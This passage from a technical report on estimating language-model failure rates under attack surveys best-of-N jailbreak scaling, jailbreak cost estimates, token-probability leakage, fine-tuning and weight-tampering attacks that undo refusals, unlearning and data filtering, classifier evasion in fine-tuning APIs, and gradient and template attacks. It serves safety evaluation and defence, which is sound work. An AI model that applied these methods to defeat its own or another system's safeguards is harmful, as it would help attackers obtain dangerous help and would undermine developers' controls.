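The reason is that *n* attempts will break nearly all requests whose chance of breaking on each attempt is well above 1/*n*. Most of the requests that remain have a chance below about 1/*n*, and the share of all requests with chances that low shrinks in proportion to *n*⁻ᵅ. More attempts quickly reduce the chance that any single request stays unbroken, but the requests that remain are increasingly hard to break.

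### What 10,000 attempts achieved

Hughes and colleagues' attack sends random variations of the same request until one gets a harmful answer. It doesn't use earlier replies to choose later variations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the harmful requests when asked once in plain wording. It answered 41% with up to 100 varied attempts per request and 78% with up to 10,000.

Neither of the simple cases fits these figures. If all requests had been equally hard, 41% after 100 attempts would imply 99.5% after 1,000. If a fixed group of requests had been vulnerable and the rest safe, the rate would have stayed near 41%. The researchers instead fitted the curve

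−log(success rate) = *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ.

When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(success rate) nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is the same power law. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their forecasts tended to be too low for the models the attack eventually broke most often.

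Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the curve comes from. In the same data, they found that the log measure fell exponentially for each request, as the formula (1 − θ)ⁿ implies, and that only the average followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of requests near θ = 0 behaves like θᵇ⁻¹. A beta distribution satisfies this with *b* = α, but so do other distributions. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow it down.

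Success here means getting one harmful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues reused a successful prompt, it worked only about 20% of the time. An attacker who needs answers to ten requests drawn at random from the set would have about an 8% chance of getting all ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The requests in a real project would be related, so their chances of success wouldn't be independent, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

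### Forecasting large numbers of attempts from small ones

Few evaluators can make 10,000 attempts at every request, so they need to forecast from smaller tests. Applying 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ to each request's measured success rate gives the wrong forecast for requests that never succeeded in the test, because it puts their chance of ever succeeding at zero. Under the beta distribution in the table, 64% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, and nearly half of those would break within the next 900.

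Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures instead. They then start from the unbroken share measured at *n* attempts and scale it to a larger number *N*:

unbroken share at *N* = unbroken share at *n* × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ.

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should be unbroken after 1,000. The researchers tested the beta method with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case with GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, while the obvious method predicted 77.2% and the beta method 89.4%.

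Inverting the formula also gives an estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted number of attempts per request needed to succeed on 95% of requests was 466, and the actual number was 484. This form suits a safety estimate well because it directly gives an attempt budget.

Comparing attacks on a single attempt can be misleading. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random variations of a request did worse than a specially trained attacking model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. A developer who tested each attack once and kept the one that did better would have chosen the wrong attack for estimating the risk from someone who keeps trying.

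Drawing a straight line through the early results on a logarithmic chart is riskier than fitting the distribution. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the plotted points aren't independent, because they come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others. A small test can also miss the part of the curve that matters later. Suppose the unbroken share after *n* attempts is 0.9/*n* + 0.1/*n*⁰·¹. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten, and a straight line through those points predicts 0.5% after 1,000. The true share would be 5%, because the second term shrinks slowly.

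Kazdan and colleagues recommend spending more of the test budget on requests that haven't yet caused a failure. A forecast for 1,000 attempts depends heavily on whether a hard request has a 1 in 500 or a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure on each attempt, but hardly at all on whether an easy one has a 25% or a 75% chance, since at either rate it would cause a failure almost immediately.

### The exponent may not stay fixed

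The power law itself is in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested small open models with up to 10,000 attempts per request and found that the exponent kept rising, in one set of results from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli's model assumes that the logarithm of a request's chance of success roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does.

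Biroli fitted both approaches to 100 attempts per request and forecast up to 10,000. The beta method's estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on two models, while Biroli's were off by about 1.2 on both. If the exponent does rise, a fixed power law will predict too many unbroken requests and underestimate the attacker. That would fit the low forecasts in the 2024 experiments. But most of Biroli's attacks altered the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an API doesn't allow. A smaller test with altered text supported the same structure.

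Biroli also gives a plausible explanation for claims that the curve eventually turns exponential. A test set has a hardest request, and once there are enough attempts to break even that one, the average follows the curve for that single request, which falls exponentially. The change comes from the test set rather than the model, and an attacker may care about a harder request that isn't in the set.

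The beta method seems good enough for forecasting to ten times the number of attempts tested. For a forecast to a hundred times that number, an estimator should either fit both curves and report the range, or run a few thousand more attempts on a random sample of the unbroken requests. There is little evidence on current frontier models, since these forecasting tests used older or smaller ones.

### False alarms add up too

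Automated attacks require an automated judge, and the judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts just as successful attacks do. Suppose a judge wrongly counts one in 1,000 harmless replies as failures. A model that never fails would then appear to fail on 0.1% of requests after one attempt each, about 10% after 100, and 63% after 1,000.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged. One judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, and found failures on all 50 requests. A second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, found failures on half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

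The judges in Biroli's experiments disagreed even more. Of the same replies, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The curves had the same shape under either judge, but the absolute success rates depend on the judge. Hughes and colleagues dealt with the problem by reading every flagged reply themselves, which is slow but probably necessary for high-stakes failures.

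A reply correctly flagged as harmful may still not be usable. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to a defended version of Llama 3.1 8B and got harmful replies to 67 of the requests. Only 24 of those 67 requests drew a reply with operationally useful detail. If the failure under study is usable help, the relevant figure is 24% of the 100 requests.

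### Blocking 99.8% of attempts

Developers often report the share of attack attempts that a defence blocks. Zhang and colleagues show that this share can be a poor measure of the risk from an attacker with API access. They tested two defences on the open model Gemma 2 9B, again with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. Having the model assess a request before answering it stopped 99.8% of attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%.

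The first defence let through about 20 of 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 requests, while the second let through about 440, concentrated on 10 requests. An attacker who makes one attempt is therefore about 20 times more likely to succeed against the second defence, but one who makes 100 attempts does about as well against either.

The first defence also seems vulnerable to repeated attempts. The model produces its safety verdict along with its answer, and both involve chance, so an attacker who resends the same request may get a different verdict. A separate classifier with fixed settings always gives the same verdict on the same text, so resending an unchanged request gains nothing, although varying the request might still work.

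The same point affects how evaluators count attempts. In an early version of their tests, Zhang and colleagues turned off the model's randomness while one attack sent identical text each time. Its 100 attempts therefore amounted to one, and the formula 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ didn't apply. They now recommend counting the distinct replies. A low count can mean that the test is faulty, or just that a filter is returning the same refusal.

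### The price of a reusable method

An attacker with a longer project wants a method that keeps working. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding one through an API. The researchers built 1,500 attack variants from 67 components, most of which they adapted from public sources. A program made 1,000 of the variants by combining components at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500 without tuning them to a particular model.

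The researchers tested the variants on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they used three stages:

1. They tried every variant on eight requests in each domain and kept it for that domain if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the domain and again required success on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

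| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak appears in the table if it was universal in at least one domain. The technical report's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the report doesn't support the claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked across every domain tested.

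False alarms have almost no effect on which variants meet the 75% criterion, because a useless variant would need at least 54 of them in 72 requests to pass. Missed successes matter more, since the automated judges missed 23.6% of the replies that people considered successful and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others as successes. If those rates apply evenly, a variant that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the test. It would need to work on about 98% to score 75% on average. The counts in the table are therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

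### How the cost estimate works

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The technical report also has a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who goes through the variants in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. It multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants per success × duplication factor.

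The attacker first tries each variant on eight requests. A variant that succeeds on at least four goes on to a longer test with 103 attempts in total. That number comes from a standard calculation: 103 attempts are enough to recognise a variant with an 85% success rate four times out of five, while accepting one with a 75% rate only one time in 20. If a share *s* of variants passes the first check, the average number of attempts per variant is

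8 + *s* × (103 − 8).

The researchers calculate "variants per success" by dividing the number of variants by the sum of their estimated probabilities of passing both checks. The duplication factor is 1 when the successful variants share no components, and it rises as they become versions of the same idea.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of variants pass the first check. Each variant then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. If one variant in 50 passes both checks, a success costs about $44. A duplication factor of 2 would raise the estimate to about $88.

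The duplication factor is hard to justify for the attacker in this estimate, who draws at random from the pool, because such an attacker finds a success just as quickly whether or not the successful variants resemble each other. The factor makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might not include the one idea that works.

Outside biology, finding a universal jailbreak by this method costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of method. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the elaborate estimate is $206. If the attacker skips the first check and puts every variant through the long test, the median estimate across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under every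 setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

All the prices also cover only the queries, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. An estimator has to add the cost of the attacker's time, of building similar tools, and of any accounts the provider closes.

### What "more than $14,200" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula would divide by zero successes and give an infinite cost. The researchers instead use the rule of three, which also gives an upper bound on a natural failure rate. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the share of working variants in the pool is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. An attacker drawing from that pool would need to try more than 330 variants on average to find one that works. The report estimates that this would cost more than $14,200.

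The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the average amount an attacker would have to spend, though the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. Even if the average were exactly $14,200, a random search would have about a 10% chance of succeeding within $1,500. If several attackers searched separately, one of them could easily succeed for much less than the average.

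The figure also doesn't measure how strong each model's defences are. Every combination of model and domain without a success, including biology on Grok 4.5, has the same $14,200 bound. A larger search with no successes would have produced a higher bound for the same model.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to this way of searching. The expert built variants from the same components, but 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and 46% were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 1.8%. Good judgement therefore reduced the number of variants needed per success by a factor of 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, before anyone adjusted an attack to its target.

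FAR.AI left out attacks that learn from the target's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Such attacks can need far fewer attempts than random guessing. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, so random guessing takes hundreds of thousands of attempts to open it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 60 attempts are enough. A refusal rarely gives such a clear signal, but any signal invalidates a calculation that assumes random draws.

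The same limit applies to the methods for forecasting the success of repeated attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that use earlier replies, because their mathematics assumes a request's chance of success stays the same across attempts. For Claude Fable 5, an estimator can use FAR.AI's result as evidence of how the model performs against attackers who recombine known methods without adapting them. Estimating failure against attackers who adapt requires separate tests with adaptive attacks.

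The leaderboard's tests without any attack give a useful minimum estimate of failure. The researchers sent each of 360 plain requests ten times. Claude Fable 5 answered none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Anthropic's API rejected all the plain requests to Fable 5 before the model could reply, so an attacker could not exploit the model's randomness just by repeating them.

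### More places to write

According to Timm and colleagues, an API customer may be able to write the model's standing instructions, supply earlier turns of the conversation (including replies the model never gave), and define tools and their results. A chat user usually controls only their own messages. Testers who send only ordinary messages will therefore miss part of what an API attacker can do.

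Attacks can also use images or audio, which may work better or worse than text. With up to 7,200 attempts, Hughes and colleagues' attack succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o in text and 56% in images. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, its success rate was about 10 percentage points higher in audio than in text. Attacks in different formats may also succeed on different requests, so an attacker who can use every format may succeed on more requests than with the best single one.

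### More to see in each reply

Some APIs return token probabilities, which can show an attacker whether a change to a request makes a harmful answer more likely, even while the model still refuses. Suppose a change raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 100,000. An attacker who tries each version once and sees only the replies will almost certainly get two refusals and learn nothing. If the API also returns the relevant probabilities, the same two queries can reveal the increase.

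Withholding the probabilities makes them harder to obtain, but an attacker can still estimate one by sending the same request many times and counting the results. Measuring a 1% probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 queries. Rounding also makes small probabilities harder to measure, because any probability below 0.005 appears as zero when reported to two decimal places.

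*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar et al., 2026) compared two interfaces to one OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna. The model had to choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. The attacker could add text to the material under review but couldn't change the question or the options. The model failed if it chose the wrong answer the attacker wanted. One interface returned a probability for every option. The other was an ordinary chat interface, where the researchers estimated the probabilities by sampling nine replies.

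| | Interface with probabilities | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produced the chosen wrong answer | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| Cases where the attacker could produce every wrong answer | 77.2% | 45.2% |
| Cost per success | $0.0067 | $0.0478 |

These results count only cases that the model decided correctly without an attack. When the researchers let the model reason at length in the chat interface, the attack success rate fell further, to 59.9%.

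The gap of nearly 12 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of token probabilities, because the interfaces also differed in their hidden instructions, in whether the model saw the option names, and in how much chance affected its answers. The only evidence that both used the same weights is that they reported the same model name. Birur and colleagues say that separating these effects would require the provider's help or a controlled test with identical weights. The comparison still shows that a success rate for one interface can be badly wrong for another, even when the model name is the same.

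In this setting, the operator chooses which interface the planted text goes through. Text that the researchers developed through the interface that gives probabilities worked only 28.0% of the time when they sent it through the chat interface. An operator using the chat interface could start from an estimate of 28.0% if the attacker practised only on the other interface, but should use 76.5% if the attacker can practise on the chat interface too.

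## Estimating failure when the attacker can fine-tune the model or has its weights

The attackers in the last two sections could not change the model, so they had to search for inputs that made it fail. An attacker who can retrain the model can remove the safeguard instead. A fine-tuning customer can do this only through the provider, while someone who has the weights, whether published or stolen, can do it in private.

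An attacker can use the weights in two ways, and each needs a separate failure estimate. They can alter a copy and get answers from it, or they can study a copy to find inputs that work on someone else's deployment, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. Altering a copy is enough for someone who wants forbidden instructions, but someone who wants the shop's customer records has to attack the deployment.

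### Why the estimate moves from refusal to capability

For an altered copy, the conditional failure probability has two parts:

P(F | *a*, *b*, *k*) = *r* × *c*,

where *r* is the probability that the attacker gets the model to comply within their budget, and *c* is the probability that the complying model then gives a usable answer. If *r* is close to 1, the estimate is simply *c*, and the released model's refusal rate tells us almost nothing.

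One model might refuse 99.9% of forbidden requests but give a usable answer to 40% of those it complies with. A second model, trained on less of the relevant knowledge, might refuse only half but give a usable answer to just 3% of those it complies with. Someone typing plain requests into a chat window would get a usable answer 0.04% of the time from the first model and 1.5% of the time from the second. Someone with the weights could remove the refusals, which would raise those rates to 40% and 3%.

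The evidence puts *r* close to 1. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, with up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model reached at least 0.74, including five with published defences. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

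These scores count only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B was one whose knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to everything but probably can't help much. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

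Some defences aim to survive retraining, but an attacker with the weights may not need to retrain. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two attacks that need little compute and no training. On one set of harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the more effective attack raised the success rate from 2% to 73% when the model was protected by a defence called SEAM, and from 5% to 26% when it was protected by TAR. The 73% and 26% figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With a single variant, chosen in advance on other requests, the rates were 58% and 6%. The higher figures are the right ones for an attacker who can recognise a good answer, because trying all 96 variants takes very little compute.

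The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In the talk, Davies gives no figure and says only that defenders have made much less progress where attackers can change the weights. If "15 times easier" means one-fifteenth the hours of expert work, seven hours on a closed model would correspond to about 28 minutes on an open one.

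For most attackers the difference is larger, because they can use somebody else's work. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once such a version exists, a beginner only has to download it to get a model without the refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

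Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate *c* for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release. They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges.

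The biology results show that a released model's score can be misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on examples made for that purpose.

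Retraining added little in cybersecurity, mainly because the released model had never refused those tasks. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints, every version failed every test on a simulated network. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more than retraining. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional set with about 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

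Overall, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The two models scored about the same on biology tests run by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

This approach is a good model for other estimates, but it gives only a minimum for *c*. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that they didn't try further pretraining on material OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have more time than the testers did. A developer can't recall published weights, so people can apply methods from 2026 or 2030 to a model released in 2025. Anyone estimating *c* should therefore specify how long the estimate is meant to hold.

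OpenAI also found that the release would add little to what attackers could already do with other open models. That matters for the decision to release, but it doesn't lower the conditional failure probability. The researchers warn that a series of releases could each add very little to attackers' capabilities but together raise them to a dangerous level.

### Suppressed knowledge comes back

If refusals can't protect a published model, the developer can try to reduce *c* by making the model ignorant of dangerous subjects. *Unlearning* trains a finished model to lose knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress potentially dangerous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only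 the input and six that tampered with the model itself.

The table gives accuracy for the original model and four of the eight methods on four-way multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is a general conversation score out of 10.

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
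| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

In tests that changed only the inputs, representation rerouting appeared to have removed the knowledge almost completely. Fine-tuning recovered most of it within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but the model it protected could barely hold a conversation.

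### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The stronger filter removed documents that contained several terms from a list related to biological threats, which were about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on those subjects and about as well on others.

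The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The models still substantially resisted learning this material after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a competing defence applied after training.

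Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost about $170 at $5 per processor-hour, the price used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Withstanding such an attack is a real achievement for a safeguard on published weights, but it is little evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against an attacker with OpenAI's seven-figure budget.

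Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that the attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence prevented this, but no defence in the study resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can already find the right passage may gain less from the model. The estimator should therefore decide whether the attacker has such passages and, if so, test the model with them.

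The amount of data removed seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear drop in the model's biology scores compared with a similar model trained without the reduction.

### Does filtering really slow an attacker down?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the Deep Ignorance models and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They rewrote some of the weights so that every output stayed the same but the model learned at a different speed. Rewriting them this way needs no data or training.

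A tiny example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its output is *u* × *v*. With weights of 2 and 3, the output is 6. With weights of 6 and 1, it is also 6. Now take one training step of size η to increase the output. The gradient for each weight is the value of the other, so the new output is

(*u* + η*v*)(*v* + η*u*) ≈ *uv* + η(*u*² + *v*²).

The output rises by about 13η in the version with weights 2 and 3, and by about 37η in the one with weights 6 and 1. Two models with identical outputs can therefore learn at very different speeds, and an attacker can choose the faster one.

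The table shows accuracy after 293 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rosati and colleagues argue that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once an attacker can do this, but their results support a more limited claim. Rewriting closed the whole gap on the questions used in the attack, but a model can memorise those. On held-out questions, which are a better test of whether the knowledge came back, it closed about 60% of the gap. The remaining gap of six percentage points is uncertain because there were only three runs.

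Their theoretical result is harder to dismiss. They construct a model that contains no information about the answers an attacker wants it to give, yet learns them in a single training step. Proving that a developer removed the information therefore can't by itself guarantee that an attacker needs many steps to put it back. An estimate of failure should depend on how much training the fastest-learning equivalent version of the model needs, which may be much less than the released version needs.

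### Making the knowledge harder to learn

Besides filtering the training data, developers can periodically train the model to get worse at the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data, then used some of the removed documents for one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train the model on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

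| Parameters | Filtering documents | Unlearning after filtering | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering documents and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

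Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, with little damage to general ability. This is encouraging, especially if the trend continues in larger models, but the attack still takes very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one data-centre processor can do in roughly a minute.

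Restoring useful medical knowledge would probably take more training than the table suggests, because predicting medical papers well isn't the same as knowing medicine. When the attacks ended, the suppressed models still did worse than the document-filtered ones on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker used the best learning rate and schedule for each model, but an attacker who also edited the weights directly might do better.

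Headline figures for filtering don't always measure how well it resists fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that removing individual medical tokens slowed their largest models' learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. That figure compares models before any attack. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, an attacker needed only about twice as many tokens to undo this kind of filtering as to undo document filtering. The study of protein models found that fine-tuning could restore nearly all the performance lost to filtering, though this took more resources for larger models.

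Developers' own tests tend to overstate protection. A review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. An estimator should therefore avoid calling a model "tamper-resistant" without stating the attacker's budget. It is more informative to estimate *c* separately for attackers who spend nothing, $200 and $1 million, and to say which estimates rest on tests.

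### Fine-tuning through a provider

A fine-tuning customer can change a model's weights without having a copy of them. According to Che and colleagues, Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on as few as ten examples could jailbreak it. Providers have since added checks. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual one, in which classifiers scan the customer's dataset and the provider rejects the dataset if too much of it is flagged.

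These checks haven't been enough. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports near-maximum harmfulness scores for models from several major providers, including closed models whose fine-tuning services screened the data. A basic weakness is that the classifiers look at examples one at a time. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes datasets that weaken a model's safeguards even though no single example looks harmful.

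Checking the finished model as well as the data should catch more attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested an AI agent that used the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning to rate the risk. The more than 1,400 audits covered eight attacks that basic screening of the data misses and five harmless fine-tuned models. The agent detected some covert attacks that ordinary safety tests had also missed. It had more trouble with models whose safeguards customers had slightly weakened by accident.

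A provider's catch rate is as ambiguous as an attack success rate. If the checks miss a random 10% of malicious training jobs, an attacker needs ten jobs on average, and perhaps ten accounts. If they always miss one kind of dataset, an attacker who knows of it needs only one job. After a dataset passes, the attacker still has to use the modified model under the provider's monitoring and output filters, so *r* should include the chance of getting past those too.

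Providers also control how much training a customer can do. Hossain and colleagues tested two tamper defences against an attack limited to at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. After tuning, one defence reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model in the comparison still scored at least 0.82. A defence that offers almost no protection for published weights could therefore help behind a fine-tuning service if the provider enforces similar limits.

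### Using a copy to attack someone else's deployment

When the target is someone else's deployment, an attacker with the weights can use gradients from a copy to develop an input without risking an account, and then send the finished input to the target.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of attack with two that need no weights. One used ready-made templates, and the other used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Each attack had ten steps per request, and another model judged the replies. The table shows success rates on 200 harmful requests.

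| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The estimate for an attacker who has Tulu 3's weights should be at least 90%, even though the table lists 54% for an attack that uses them, because that attacker can also use the templates, which succeed 90% of the time. The estimate may need to be higher, because the three attacks could succeed on different requests. If their successes were independent, at least one attack would work on about 99% of requests, but in practice the same requests are probably hard for all three.

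The 54% also comes from only ten steps of the gradient attack. That attack started from scratch on each request, while the templates used methods other people had already found. An attacker who ran more steps would probably do better with gradients, but we can't tell from this result how much better.

Larger models resisted the gradient attack much more than the template attack. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the average computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the gradient attack, from 20 to 400 trillion operations, but only 2.8-fold for the template attack, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. A developer who measured only gradient attacks would greatly overestimate the protection that comes with size. Both attacks need so little computation that few attackers would notice it. A full run of 200 requests with the gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours on one processor,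 or one to three minutes per request. The template attack took at most about 18 seconds per request.

The last two rows of the table show that safety training can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Extra training made Qwen3 4B more resistant to rewriting but raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the increase to training on natural-language attacks, which look very different from the inputs a gradient search produces. Tulu 3 also became easier to attack later in its training. Templates worked on 50% of requests after the first stage and on 90% for the final version.

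An attacker who doesn't have the target's weights can try a transfer attack, developed on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this against Qwen3-8B, and 15% of attacks succeeded. They identify the practice model as the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B in their results but as a version of Tulu 3 8B in their methods, so it isn't clear how similar it was to the target. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more work on the same practice model would have added little, but a model more like the target might have helped.

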